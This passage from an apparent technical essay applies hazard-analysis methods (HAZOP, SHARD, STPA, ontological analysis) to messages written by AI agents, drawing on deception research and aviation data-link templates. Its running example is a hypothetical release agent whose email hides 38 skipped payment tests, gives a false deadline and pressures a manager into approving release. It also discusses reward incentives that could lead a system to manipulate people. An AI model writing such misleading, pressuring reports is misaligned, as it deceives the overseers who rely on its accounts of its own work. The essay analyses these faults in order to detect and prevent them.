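Aftab's larger case study is of Hinata, a pseudonym for an agent that several NHS trusts already use. It telephones patients after cataract surgery, asks about five symptoms (redness, severe pain, disturbed vision, new floaters and flashing lights) and decides whether the patient needs a clinical review. Human supervisors can read the transcript and overrule the agent's decision.

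Aftab applied SHARD to the information flows inside this system and between the system and its supervisors. The deviations included the agent recording nothing for a symptom, recording the wrong answer, or misclassifying what the patient meant. A supervisor might also enter a decision too early, enter the wrong one, or not enter one. Most of the failures that could lead to harm came from the software that interprets the patient's words.

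These deviations lead to four clinical hazards:

- The agent fails to refer a patient who needs a review.
- It refers a patient who does not need one.
- The referral comes too late.
- The agent mistakes the patient for someone else.

In workshops, developers and clinicians judged all four unlikely. They considered an unnecessary referral minor and the other three major, because a missed retinal detachment can permanently damage a patient's sight.

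The agent's own messages get much less attention. An appendix applies the five guidewords to the flow called "response generation". "Omission" means the agent produces no response, and "late" means it produces a delayed one. The appendix marks "commission" and "early" as not applicable. For "value", it gives the deviation as "Incorrect response generated".

The two guidewords marked as not applicable are surprising. Elsewhere in the thesis, Aftab's example of commission is an unnecessary or out-of-context response, which is a fault in this same flow. An agent on the telephone could also speak too early by interrupting a patient who is still describing a symptom.

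The "value" entry does not specify which responses would be incorrect, or which of those would be dangerous. Another appendix table, for the stored texts the agent builds its responses from, adds that wording may be unnatural or ambiguous and that patients may misunderstand it. This leads to a requirement that responses be "grammatically correct and clinically unambiguous". The sentence "You do not need to see a doctor" meets that requirement even if the patient has just reported flashing lights.

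The analysis of Hinata does not need to be much more detailed, because Hinata chooses its responses from templates that its developers wrote, and a team can read them all. Hinata is not a large language model, and Aftab leaves systems built on such models to future work. The case study therefore shows that guidewords can find ways for an agent to misunderstand a patient, but it offers little evidence about messages that an agent composes freely.

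To evaluate the work, Aftab interviewed one technical and two clinical people in two sessions of about 40 and 30 minutes. They agreed that the four hazards were realistic. Aftab analysed the interviews alone, and no second reader checked the coding. Reviewers of a finished list can fairly easily tell whether its items are realistic, but they may not notice what is missing. The interviews also could not show whether another analyst would have filled in the SHARD tables the same way. No patients took part, which Aftab names as a limitation.

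### The guidewords applied to the release email

The release email needs a design intent before anyone can apply a guideword to it. Suppose the intent is to tell the manager, before the release decision, which tests passed, which failed or did not run, and when the contract deadline is.

| Guideword | Question | What it finds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | Are the test results missing altogether? | Nothing |
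| More | Is any quantity too high? | Nothing, unless the analyst treats urgency as a quantity |
| Less | Is any quantity too low? | The manager appears to have hours left and really has a week |
| As well as | Does the email say anything beyond the intent? | An order to release, and a warning about losing the contract |
| Part of | Is some of the intended content missing? | The 38 tests that did not run |
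| Reverse | Does the email say the opposite of what it should? | Nothing in the test results, although it urges release when the tests call for a hold |
| Other than | Has something replaced the intended content? | A false deadline in place of the real one |

This is a much better result than the single entry under "provided". "Part of" identifies the omission, "other than" the false deadline, and "as well as" at least draws attention to the sentence that puts pressure on the manager. The deadline appears twice, which is harmless. Pumfrey notes that two guidewords can suggest the same deviation, and asks only that analysts treat similar cases consistently.

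"As well as" also flags "38 skipped as usual", the false reassurance that the form with three fields missed, because "as usual" goes beyond the intent. But it flags "Good afternoon" and "thanks for your patience" too. The analyst has to look at every addition, with no criterion for which ones are dangerous. A real deadline that the intent didn't mention would also be an addition, and the manager might badly need it.

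No guideword points to the misleading first sentence, which is true and belongs in the email. That gap does no harm here, because correcting the omission also corrects the false impression. But another email could say "All 412 tests that ran have passed" in its first line and not mention the skipped tests until its fortieth. It would contain everything intended and nothing extra, and a busy manager could still believe that every test ran.

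### The objection about "value" and design intent

SHARD does worse on the same email. The 38 tests could count as a partial omission, but the false deadline and the misleading first sentence both fall under "value", and so does the pressure if it fits anywhere. An analyst could correctly fill in the table with "value: the email is wrong" without learning what is wrong with it.

Pumfrey's own instructions show the problem. For most of the guidewords, Pumfrey suggests variants to consider, such as an omission that happens once, repeatedly or at regular intervals, but there are none for "value" because wrong values depend so heavily on the application. For communications systems, Pumfrey advises analysts to examine the routing and control data in detail but treat the content of each message as a single item. Nobody can work out the effect of every possible corruption of a telephone call, so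 the analyst assumes that the call is to the emergency services and protects it accordingly.

Pumfrey's trials suggest some caution about dividing "value" into more specific guidewords, perhaps drawn from theories of communication. The aircraft team began with a table of precise guidewords tailored to each type of data, and kept having to revise the table and return to pages they had already finished. They preferred a few general words that started discussions. They also thought the traditional HAZOP words would be less relevant than SHARD's. That may be right for aircraft data, but the traditional words work better on the release email, because four of them separate faults that SHARD would mostly put in one cell.

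The other half of the objection is more serious. The table worked because it began with a design intent written with this email's faults in mind. Engineers have a drawing that shows what each pipe should carry, but when an agent writes whatever a situation seems to require, no one has decided in advance what its next email should say. The analyst could fall back on a general intent, such as "the message should be accurate and helpful". The guidewords would then produce deviations like "the message is not accurate", which every analyst already knows is possible.

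### Writing an intent for each purpose

The best reply is that an agent's messages may be open-ended while the purposes they serve are not. The release agent writes to people for perhaps half a dozen reasons, and its developers can write an intent for each. Three of them might look like this:

| Purpose | Design intent | A deviation suggested by "part of" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report results before a release decision | State which tests passed, failed or did not run, and the real deadline | The email leaves out the tests that did not run |
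| Ask permission to skip a test | Name the test, what it covers and why the agent wants to skip it | The email gives the reason but not what the test covers |
| Warn that a live version has a fault | State the fault, when it began and which customers it affects | The email describes the fault but not that customers are paying twice |

Three purposes and seven guidewords give 21 questions, and every analyst who accepts the purposes gets the same 21, so a reviewer can see whether someone skipped one. Analysts may still answer differently, but they can compare their answers question by question, which they couldn't do under "provided". An analyst can also derive the purposes without hindsight, from the recipient's responsibilities, which is how Leveson and Thomas work out what feedback a controller needs.

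Pumfrey's rules support this approach more than the advice about telephone calls suggests. Under these rules, the analyst should examine each part of a record in a flow separately if the recipient uses the parts for different things. In Pumfrey's example, a lift's motor receives a speed, a direction and a start or stop signal, and an error in each has a different effect. The manager likewise uses the number of skipped tests to decide whether to release and the deadline to decide how long they can wait. Each should have its own row, so that "value" no longer has to cover the whole email.

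However, an intent can itself be unsafe. Suppose the company writes the purpose as "get the manager to approve the release before the deadline". The release email hardly deviates from that purpose. SHARD guards against this by telling analysts to check that the intended operation is safe before they apply any guideword. They need to know the hazards to make that check, so guidewords work better as an addition to STPA than as a replacement for it.

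The reply is also weaker for general assistants. The release agent has a definite job, and its developers know what its emails are for. A general assistant answers questions on any subject, so its developers, like those of Pumfrey's telephone exchange, can't know which conversations it will carry. They could write intents for the common purposes, but they would need a catch-all category for the rest. For messages in that category, the analyst would have to adopt the exchange's solution and assume that any of them could be the call to the emergency services.

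## Guidewords for misleading, withholding and pressuring content

None of HAZOP's guidewords describes a true sentence that leaves a false impression, or a real deadline that rushes the reader. An analyst could add words for both faults by studying the release email, but the list would then include only what that analyst happened to think of. A more principled list would start from a theory of how messages go wrong. Philosophers and communication researchers have several such theories, which cover misleading and withholding content better than they cover pressure.

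### Grice's four maxims

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people understand each other because they assume that everyone in a conversation is cooperating, so that each contribution suits the purpose of the exchange. Grice broke this assumption down into four maxims, which Gilbert (2012), in *I Never Said That!*, summarises roughly like this:

- Quality: say what is true.
- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
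- Relation: stay on the subject.
- Manner: be clear and unambiguous.

Grice borrowed the four names from Kant, which doesn't show that the list is complete. He also mentioned that conversations follow other maxims, such as "be polite", but set them aside.

Readers use the maxims to work out what a writer means beyond the literal words. In one of Grice's examples, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner. The passer-by hasn't said that the garage is open, but the driver assumes it is, because a closed garage would be no help. Grice called this kind of suggestion an implicature. People also break maxims openly without misleading anyone. Gilbert gives the example "that class makes me sick", which listeners don't normally take literally.

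"All 412 tests that ran have passed" works like the remark about the garage. A cooperative writer would mention that 38 tests were skipped, so a busy manager who sees no mention of skipped tests concludes that there were none. But a suspicious manager could use the same maxims to work out that some were skipped, since the words "that ran" are unnecessary if every test ran and the agent may have had a reason to include them. Grice's theory can explain either reading, but it doesn't predict which one a particular manager will reach.

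### Information Manipulation Theory

In 1992 the communication researcher Steven McCornack used the maxims to explain deception. According to his Information Manipulation Theory, a message deceives because it covertly breaks one or more maxims while the reader still assumes the writer is cooperating. Kim (2008), in *Nunch’i and Deception*, explains how the theory brought together faults that earlier researchers had catalogued separately. Falsehood breaks quality, concealment breaks quantity, changing the subject breaks relation, and equivocation breaks manner.

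McCornack and four colleagues tested the idea in the same year. Each participant read about a situation and one of five replies, then rated how honest the reply was. One reply was honest, and each of the others broke a single maxim. Later researchers repeated the experiment elsewhere, often with a story about cheating in a romantic relationship. In Kim's story, a student called Mike ignores a professor's email so that he can go to Niagara Falls, and the professor later asks whether he got the email.

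The table shows the average ratings, from 1 (dishonest) to 7 (honest). The first six rows come from Kim's comparison of studies. The last comes from Gilbert's experiment with 167 students, with its ratings converted to the same scale.

| Study | Honest reply | False | Leaves something out | Changes the subject | Vague |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan, 1992 (the original) | 5.47 | 1.74 | 4.20 | 2.93 | 3.43 |
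| Hawaii, 1995 | 5.46 | 2.13 | 3.85 | 3.43 | 3.67 |
| Arizona, 1996 | 5.41 | 1.82 | 4.51 | 3.25 | 3.92 |
| Hong Kong, 1999 | 4.94 | 3.34 | 4.90 | 3.50 | 4.61 |
| American students, 2008 | 6.49 | 1.54 | 2.92 | 2.97 | 2.45 |
| Korean students, 2008 | 5.44 | 1.71 | 3.23 | 2.24 | 2.55 |
| Hawaii, 2012 | 6.05 | 1.54 | 2.73 | 2.82 | 2.75 |

Participants everywhere rated the false reply as the least honest. They mostly saw the other three faults as dishonest too, which somewhat supports giving each its own guideword. The exception was Hong Kong, where participants rated the reply that left something out almost exactly as honest as the honest one. The low scores in Kim's own study may be partly due to its design, because participants rated all the replies and always saw the false one before the other faulty ones, which could have made those look worse.

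The middling scores for omission are harder to interpret, because an average near 4 can hide disagreement about whether the reply was deceptive at all. Kim reports that Levine, one of McCornack's co-authors, later looked at how individual ratings were spread out. Ratings of the vague reply clustered around the middle of the scale, so people apparently found it moderately deceptive. Ratings of the omission split into two groups, with some people thinking the reply was honest and others thinking it was deceptive.

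Gilbert also found the faults hard to separate. Participants rated how well each reply kept to each maxim, on a scale from 4 to 28. The reply that changed the subject should have scored worst on relation, but it scored lower on quantity (10.92) and manner (10.26) than on relation (11.65). This makes sense, because someone who changes the subject also leaves the question unanswered. Two analysts could easily notice the same fault in an email and file it under different maxims.

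Another limitation of the ratings for hazard analysis is that participants knew the truth and judged how dishonest the reply was. Nobody measured whether a reader who didn't know the truth would have believed it. Participants judged the omission the mildest of the four faults in five of the seven rows, but in the release email, the omission exposes customers to untested payment code. An analyst can take the list of faults from these experiments, but shouldn't use the ratings to rank hazards.

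In *Mapping the Information Flow Within Deceptive Messages* (2026), Morrison et al. coded deceptive messages one piece of information at a time, rather than as whole replies. Falsehoods were more common than vagueness, which was more common than changing the subject. People were also more likely to falsify a piece of information the more awkward it was in the situation. Agents can't be assumed to behave the same way, but if they do, analysts should look most closely at facts that would keep an agent from its goal, which for the test agent are the skipped tests.

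### Whether breaking a maxim is enough to mislead

Jacobs et al. (1996), in *Information Manipulation Theory*, repeated McCornack's experiments and concluded that none of their results fitted the theory, although Kim describes their ratings as nearly identical to the original ones. The two sides disagreed about what makes a message deceptive. Jacobs et al. argued that an omission creates a false belief only if the reader also infers something false, and that the theory did not account for this inference. According to Gilbert, McCornack and colleagues replied that their theory described how deceivers construct messages and was never meant to explain what happens in the target's mind.

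For hazard analysis, the critics have the stronger argument. The messages "All 412 tests that ran have passed" and "I don't have the payment results yet" both omit the payment test results, but only the first is likely to make the manager think those tests passed. A manager who reads the second knows the results are missing and can wait for them. Misleading and withholding therefore need separate guidewords, even when both faults come from breaking the maxim of quantity.

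Gilbert describes an alternative to the list of four, Interpersonal Deception Theory, which has four similar dimensions and adds a fifth, the extent to which a message conveys the speaker's own thoughts and feelings. This could matter for agents that delegate work. "I checked the payment code" may be false when a subagent did the checking, and the manager may want to know which of them did it. An analyst would find the false sentence using the quality guideword, but would probably find it sooner with a guideword for whose judgement the message conveys.

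### Six guidewords from the maxims

Quality means avoiding both falsehoods and claims one can't support, and quantity means giving neither too little information nor too much. Splitting each of these in two makes six guidewords in total. The examples are variations on the release email.

| Maxim | Guideword | Question | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | False | Is anything in the message untrue? | The contract deadline is 18:00 today |
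| Quality | Unsupported | Does the agent state anything it has no evidence for? | "Payments are working", when the payment tests did not run |
| Quantity | Incomplete | Does the reader need anything that the message leaves out? | The 38 skipped tests |
| Quantity | Padded | Is there so much detail that the reader could miss the important part? | The names of all 412 tests that passed |
| Relation | Off the point | Does the message answer a different question? | The manager asks about payments, and the agent reports on the login page |
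| Manner | Unclear | Is the message ambiguous, obscure or badly ordered? | The skipped tests first appear in line 40 |

The guideword "unclear" covers the email that mentions the skipped tests only in its fortieth line. No HAZOP guideword covered that email. "Good afternoon" no longer counts as a deviation, because it doesn't break a maxim.

The guidewords still depend on somebody knowing what the message is for. An email can be incomplete only in relation to a purpose, as Grice's maxim of quantity makes explicit. But the analyst doesn't need a full design intent. HAZOP's "part of" required a list of the intended contents, whereas the purpose "help the manager decide whether to release" is enough to start asking what the manager needs.

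### Three accounts of pressure

If the deadline really were 18:00 today and the email mentioned the skipped tests, the email would satisfy all four maxims but could still rush the manager into approving the release.

Philosophers have studied this kind of influence as part of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten tactics one person might use to change another's decision, including charm, guilt trips, nagging and playing on fears. It groups most theories of what such tactics have in common under three headings: bypassing reason, trickery and pressure.

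On the first account, manipulation bypasses the target's reason, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Taken strictly, this excludes all ten of Irving's tactics, since Tonya can think about every one of them. A looser version defines manipulation as hidden influence. That covers framing, such as telling patients that an operation has a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate, which would make them less likely to choose it. An agent could similarly write "92% of tests passed" instead of "38 tests did not run". But nagging and guilt trips are hardly hidden. Defining manipulation as any non-rational influence would include them, but also graphic warnings about smoking, which few people would call manipulative.

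According to the trickery account, a manipulator gets the target to adopt a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Guilt is faulty if the target has done nothing to deserve it, and attention is faulty if it goes to something that matters less. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account but argues that it fails. One difficulty is that a teenager who nags for a phone can be manipulative without tricking anyone.

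Nagging fits better with the account of manipulation as pressure between persuasion and coercion. In an example from the medical ethicists Faden, Beauchamp and King, a doctor makes clear that they will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient could refuse, but it would be awkward. Most supporters of this account say only that some manipulation works this way, so it complements the trickery account.

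Each account suggests a guideword:

- Slanted: would the reader be likely to decide differently if the agent worded the same facts another way?
- Disproportionate: does the message create more urgency, fear or guilt than the facts justify?
- Costly to refuse: does the message attach a cost to saying no, waiting or asking a question?

All three guidewords apply to the release email, which counts the passes but leaves out the gaps, shortens a week to an afternoon, and suggests that any delay could lose a contract. "Disproportionate" is the easiest to check, because an analyst can compare the urgency in the email with the date in the contract. "Slanted" is the hardest, because the analyst has to guess how a reader would respond to an email that nobody sent.

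### Why an agent might write this way

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, consider how an AI system could come to manipulate people without its designers intending it. They describe manipulation with four features:

- Incentive: influencing people increases the reward that the system gets in training.
- Intent: the system behaves as if it were reasoning or planning about how the influence serves some objective. This makes no claim about whether the system has a mind.
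- Covertness: people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: the influence leaves people worse off.

An analyst can't determine incentives, intent, covertness or harm from the text of an email. Incentives depend on the training set-up, intent on how the system produces its behaviour, covertness on what the reader notices, and harm on what happens afterwards. Carroll and colleagues also find problems with measuring most of these. For example, asking people whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say yes.

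So the four features don't make good guidewords for content, but one of them, incentive, is useful in the step of STPA that looks for causes. Carroll and colleagues define an incentive to influence something as a path that runs from the system's actions, through that thing, to the system's reward. If the test agent's developers reward it for each version that goes live, the path runs from the email through the manager's approval to the reward. An analyst can find this path without reading any emails, and the developers can remove it by rewarding accurate reports regardless of what the manager decides. STPA's prompts about faulty sensors would not have led the analyst to this path.

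### What a message says and what it does

The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that people do things by speaking, such as promising, warning and ordering. He distinguished between the words, the act a speaker performs in saying them, and the effect on the listener. John Searle later set out conditions for each kind of act in *Speech Acts* (1969). For example, a speaker should have evidence for an assertion and needs authority over the listener to give an order.

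Whether a sentence is safe can depend on what the agent is using it to do. Suppose the agent writes "You can release at 18:00" while 38 payment tests have not run. The sentence is true and harmless if the agent is informing the manager that the servers will be free by then, but unsafe if it is recommending that the release go ahead. A true-or-false check would pass the sentence in both cases, because it would test only whether the servers will be free.

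Threats and warnings can also share their wording. "Or we lose the contract" is a warning if the customer would cancel, and a threat if the speaker would. The analyst can test a warning against the facts, but a threat needs a different check because it can be accurate and still unacceptable. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition of coercion as reducing someone's acceptable choices to one. The release email appears to do this to the manager, but only by giving a false date.

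The list should also include questions. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner proposed that people who hear a leading question assume the questioner had some evidence for asking it. If an agent asks "Should I hold the release for those unreliable payment tests?", the manager may conclude that the tests are unreliable, though the agent never asserted it.

Agents don't label their messages as advice or orders, so someone has to decide which act a message performs. STPA's assumption of worst-case surroundings suggests analysing a message as every act the recipient could reasonably take it to be. "Release by 18:00" is then analysed as both a recommendation and an order, even though the agent has no authority over the manager.

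### Crossing the act with the fault

The table below combines the acts in the release email with the three kinds of content fault. It is new and does not come from any of the theories above.

| Act | Misleading | Withholding | Pressuring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inform: "All 412 tests that ran have passed" | The manager may think there were only 412 tests | 38 payment tests did not run | Nothing |
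| Recommend: "Release by 18:00", read as advice | The manager may think the test results support a release | Waiting is also an option | The advice leaves only hours to decide |
| Order: "Release by 18:00", read as an instruction | The manager may think the agent is passing on a decision from above | The email does not say who decided | Asking a question looks like disobedience |
| Warn: "or we lose the contract" | The deadline is next week | There is time to run the missing tests | A false deadline makes any delay look costly |

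The rows come from Austin and Searle. The first two columns come from Grice and McCornack, and Jacobs et al. give the reason for keeping those two separate. The last column comes from the trickery and pressure accounts of manipulation. The cells about where the order came from depend on Searle's condition that orders require authority, and an analyst using only Grice's maxims would probably not have thought of them.

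The cell marked "Nothing" sometimes needs an entry. For example, "Everyone else has already signed off" only informs the manager, but it still applies peer pressure. A full table would also have rows for threats and questions, which this email doesn't contain. With six acts and three faults, the analyst has 18 cells to fill or rule out for each purpose the agent writes for. The guidewords suggest what to look for in each cell.

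An analyst using this table would find all the faults from the first look at the email, plus two problems that the HAZOP table covered only indirectly. The agent recommends a release without mentioning that the manager could wait, and it gives what sounds like an order without saying who decided.

The table also helps with writing a requirement about pressure. A rule can allow the agent to mention the contract but require that any release email that warns about the consequences of delay also give the source of the deadline, list the tests that did not run and say that the manager can hold the release. The agent can then pass on a real deadline, and the manager has the facts needed to question it. But the rule doesn't stop the agent from sending the same warning twelve times in an hour.

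### True, complete and still misleading

Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to stop a friend from flying by telling them about real, recent plane crashes. An analyst could call this message incomplete because it leaves out the flights that landed safely. But almost any misleading message looks incomplete once someone has identified the fact that would have corrected it. "Incomplete" is therefore useful for labelling known faults but less useful for finding new ones, much like "provided" in the standard method.

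A message can mislead even when it includes everything a reader would normally need. Suppose the agent writes "38 payment tests did not run, please hold the release", and the manager wrongly believes that another team tests payments every night. The manager may treat the missed tests as routine and release anyway. The message is true, complete and clear, and applies no pressure. Nobody could find this problem by examining the text, because the cause is a false belief the manager already had.

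### What the agent owed the reader

Calling a message "incomplete" requires a standard for what it should have contained, and people differ about that standard. Levine's two groups of raters disagreed about whether the same omission was honest.

Kim's study shows how the standard can depend on shared habits. *Nunch'i* is a Korean style of indirect communication in which listeners are expected to work out what a speaker leaves unsaid. Kim wrote replies in this style and compared them with replies that concealed something. On a scale of deceptiveness from 1 to 7, Korean students rated the concealing omission 5.44 and the indirect one 4.07. American students rated them 5.15 and 5.01, and the difference was not significant. Half of the Korean students said the indirect omission was honest when asked whether it was honest or deceptive, compared with a fifth of the Americans.

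An analyst can avoid some of this disagreement by judging messages against the recipient's responsibilities, as STPA does for feedback. The release manager needs to know about untested code whatever their culture, and they might miss the problem if an email only hints at it. Responsibilities also help to identify information that the agent should withhold, such as another customer's bank details, which the manager doesn't need in order to decide on a release.

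### Real urgency

Suppose a faulty version is already live and charging customers twice, and the agent emails, "Take it down now, customers are losing money every minute." The email contains an instruction and a warning of loss, leaves little time to think, and makes stopping to ask a question seem harmful. An analyst who used only the guideword "costly to refuse" would flag it, and a rule based on that guideword might delay a message that ought to be urgent.

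The word "disproportionate" distinguishes the two emails. Customers are losing money every minute in this case, while in the release email the contract is safe for another week. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly suggests that making Tonya feel guilty about something seriously immoral may not be manipulative. An analyst can use "costly to refuse" as a reason to look closer and "disproportionate" as the test. This works better for deadlines and losses, which have dates and amounts, than for repeated reminders or a remark such as "I'm surprised you'd want to wait", where the analyst has to judge how much disapproval would be proportionate.

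### The EU's test for manipulation

European law has its own test for manipulative AI. The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative and deceptive techniques, and Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory dates the start of the ban to 2 February 2025. The law firms DLA Piper (2025) and Arthur Cox, in *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, break the test down into conditions, all of which must hold:

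- The AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- They make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The result is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

The first condition concerns the technique itself, which for an email means its content, while the others concern its effect on the reader and the consequences. On 4 February 2025, the European Commission adopted guidelines on how it interprets the ban, but Radel-Cormann notes that they are not binding.

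When an agent writes its own emails, it is unclear whose purpose the word "purposefully" refers to. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests several possibilities, including the designers' intentions, the user's intentions and the product's purpose. Another possibility is to ask whether the harm was foreseeable, as courts do in negligence cases. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, propose looking at incentives, intent and covertness. They warn against relying too much on covertness, because a guilt trip can be manipulative without being covert.

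An analyst using STPA can list the release email as unsafe without establishing its purpose or whether it succeeded. If the manager asks about the missing tests and holds the release, nobody has made a decision they would not otherwise have made. The ban would then probably not apply, but the entry stays in the hazard analysis.

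## The view that the set of permitted messages should be limited

Guidewords help an analyst search through the messages an agent might write. If there are too many to analyse, as with 10^940 possible emails, designers can also restrict the agent to a closed message set, which is a fixed list of permitted messages or of templates with defined blanks. The telephone agent for cataract patients already works this way. Air traffic control has used a closed message set for decades, and its records show which errors the templates prevent and which still occur.

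### Numbered templates for air traffic control

Air traffic controllers traditionally talk to pilots by radio, but with controller-pilot data link communications (CPDLC) they send text to a screen in the cockpit. The controller picks a numbered template and fills in the blanks. *Chapter 14. Data Link Communications*, part of the US Federal Aviation Administration's rules for controllers, lists about 50 templates for messages to aircraft, with the purpose of each and the replies a pilot may send. Template UM46, for example, reads "CROSS (position) AT (altitude)", and the pilot can answer WILCO ("will comply"), UNABLE or STANDBY.

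Each template is an ordinary control action, and its blanks are parameters, like the braking force in the aircraft example. Applying STPA's four types of unsafe control action to 50 templates gives at most 200 questions. The blanks are easy to analyse, since an altitude can be too high or too low, and a time can be too early or too late. Sometimes the danger doesn't steadily rise or fall with altitude, because another aircraft is flying at one particular altitude, but a computer can check every altitude. A typical entry would be that the controller provides an instruction to climb to 36,000 feet while another aircraft is approaching at 35,000 feet.

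The FAA's rules also include some of the contexts in which a message is not allowed. Controllers must not use data link to clear an aircraft out of a holding pattern, or to adjust the speed of an aircraft on a procedure with published speed restrictions. These rules have almost the same form as the requirements that STPA produces.

### Why the rules restrict free text

No list of templates covers everything, so the set includes a free-text message, UM169. The FAA forbids controllers from using it for control instructions or for anything that needs an acknowledgement. The only correct reply is ROGER, which confirms only that the pilot has received the message. A meeting paper for ICAO (2019) advises controllers and pilots to avoid free text because it can be ambiguous.

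Boeing's *Inappropriate use of free text* (2015) gives a less obvious reason to limit messages. Some controllers had typed "AT" and the name of a position as free text, then added the standard template for contacting another control centre. Pilots saw what looked just like the official template for a conditional instruction, but the aircraft's computers can't interpret free text and would treat the instruction as unconditional. If a controller did the same with a climb instruction, some aircraft would load the new altitude as soon as the pilots accepted the message, and might climb early.

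Pilots misuse free text too. When controllers ask them to confirm their route, the standard reply copies the route from the aircraft's computer. One crew typed "ROUTE IS CORRECT" instead. Boeing points out that this reply conveys no information.

The "AT" example shows the risk of adding a comment box to a form. Even if an analyst examined every template and found it safe, a few typed words could still change what one of them means.

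### Errors that fixed templates did not prevent

Lennertz, Cardosi and Yost (2019), in *The Effects of Conditional Clearances on Altitude Deviations*, studied cases in which pilots left their assigned altitude. One cause was the template "AT [time] CLIMB TO [level]", which tells the crew to wait before climbing. Crews overlooked the time and climbed at once. In one report, both pilots had read and verified the message but saw only the instruction to climb.

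The error was most likely when controllers combined this template with "CLIMB TO REACH [level] BY [time]". In New York's oceanic airspace in 2017, controllers sent the "BY" template 50,695 times and the "AT" template 1,319 times. Lennertz and colleagues concluded that pilots saw the familiar instruction and missed the rare one. An analyst who examined each template separately could have missed this problem, because it was worst in the combination. Checking every ordered pair of fifty templates would mean examining 50 × 49 = 2,450 pairs, which is a lot of work but possible.

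Aviation authorities could also fix the problem at its source. They now advise controllers to begin such messages with "MAINTAIN" and the current altitude. New York's controllers did so in 6,001 of the 6,289 messages that combined the two templates between 2014 and 2017. The fix isn't perfect, since one crew had already missed the time in a message that began with "MAINTAIN". But with a closed set, engineers can at least repair a particular sentence, and the repair applies to every later message.

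It is harder to say whether data link is safer than voice. Pilot error caused 46 large height deviations over the North Atlantic in 2017. Of these, 26 followed a data link message, 10 followed a voice message, and the medium was unknown for the other 10. Lennertz and colleagues did not know what share of all instructions went by voice, so these figures don't give an error rate for either medium.

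Canada's experience with template UM79 suggests that the choice between a fixed template and a voice message is close. Controllers at Gander began using the template, which reads "CLEARED TO (position) VIA (route clearance)", for route changes in December 2024. It means that the crew should follow the listed route to the position, but Canada reported to ICAO (2025) that many crews thought they should fly there directly. According to OPSGROUP (2025), a network for flight crews and dispatchers, Gander switched to voice for these changes in May 2025. A year later, OPSGROUP (2026) reported that the template would return in July 2026, because crews can load it straight into the flight computer and avoid typing errors. Canada's air navigation service evidently considers the risk of crews misreading the template more acceptable than the risk of typing errors after a voice message.

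In June 2025, a controller made the error in the sample entry above. According to AeroInside's *United B772 and Fedex B772 over Atlantic on Jun 21st 2025* (2025), the controller meant to send a United flight at 34,000 feet directly to a navigation point, but the message also included a climb to 36,000 feet. A FedEx aircraft was coming the other way at 35,000 feet. The controller noticed immediately and cancelled the message by voice, but about two minutes later the United aircraft began to climb, reaching 34,500 feet before it descended again. AirlineGeeks' *Two 777s Lose Separation Over Atlantic* adds that the crew had earlier asked for 36,000 feet, so the mistaken altitude was the one they wanted.

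### Ontological Hazard Analysis

Aviation's templates grew out of phrases controllers already used on the radio. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld, developed a method that starts from the hazards instead. In *Ontological Analysis* (2005), he asks of any hazard analysis, "Have you thought of everything?" and "If yes, how do you know?" He argues that a team using HAZOP cannot answer these questions, because nothing in the method shows that they have listed every item to which the guidewords should apply.

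The method later became known as Ontological Hazard Analysis. An ontology, in this sense, is a list of the objects in a system, their properties and the relations between them. The analysis has four steps:

1. Describe the system in a formal language with so few words that engineers can read every distinct statement in it.
2. Go through the statements and mark the ones that are safety requirements.
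3. Add a little more detail to the language, define the old words in terms of the new ones, and translate the requirements.
4. Repeat until the description is detailed enough to build from or to analyse by ordinary methods.

Stuphorn, Sieker and Ladkin, in *Dependable Risk Analysis for Systems with E/E/PE Components*, applied this to German single-track railways that have no signals, where drivers and a dispatcher agree by radio on who may use the line. The first language has only two kinds of object, trains and sections of track, and three relations: a train is in a section, may occupy it under central control, or may occupy it under local control as a special case. This allows 256 statements, but only a couple of dozen differ in meaning, and six of those are safety requirements. One is that if a train is in a section, no other train may occupy it under central control.

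Later rounds first added stations and permissions to travel between them, then messages. The system needs four types of message: a request to proceed, a permission, a refusal and a notice of arrival. During this work, Sieker found that the legal procedure did not cover every possible situation, and filled the gaps. A programmer then wrote the procedure as code and proved that the code follows it.

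### What the method claims to complete

Stuphorn and colleagues describe their first requirements as complete "relative to the expressions of the language". This means the requirements include every safety requirement that the vocabulary can express, but the claim does not cover dangers that it cannot express. For example, the first railway language has no word for an obstruction, such as a tree across the track, so none of the 256 statements can describe one. The word is added two rounds later.

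Thomas's table for the train doors had the same limitation. Ladkin (2016), in *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, advises teams to show that they have found every hazard their criterion covers, then to look for such gaps by asking what the criterion leaves out.

A study of the network that carries messages between a car's sensors, controllers and brakes shows how much a vocabulary can leave out. The team combined 14 elements with 13 guidewords to get 182 possible deviations, of which 59 were meaningful. Their first vocabulary could express only 32% of the deviations they were working with. This rose to 84% after one round of refinement and 95% after another. The team could measure what was missing because they had first described the deviations in ordinary language.

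*Case Study*, a book chapter on the same kind of network, applies HAZOP's guidewords to the content of a message. It defines a message as corrupted if its content differs from what the sender sent. This definition suits a network, which is meant to deliver messages unchanged. But it excludes the release email's main problems, such as the false deadline, which reached the manager exactly as the agent wrote it.

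An analyst can repair this by adding terms for the outside world to the vocabulary. For the release, the objects could be tests and reports, and the relations could be "this test ran" and "this report lists this test as skipped". One requirement would then be that every report lists every test that did not run. The analyst can show that no requirement that this small language can express is missing, but the language has no words for deadlines or contracts, let alone pressure.

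### Fields for a commander's intent

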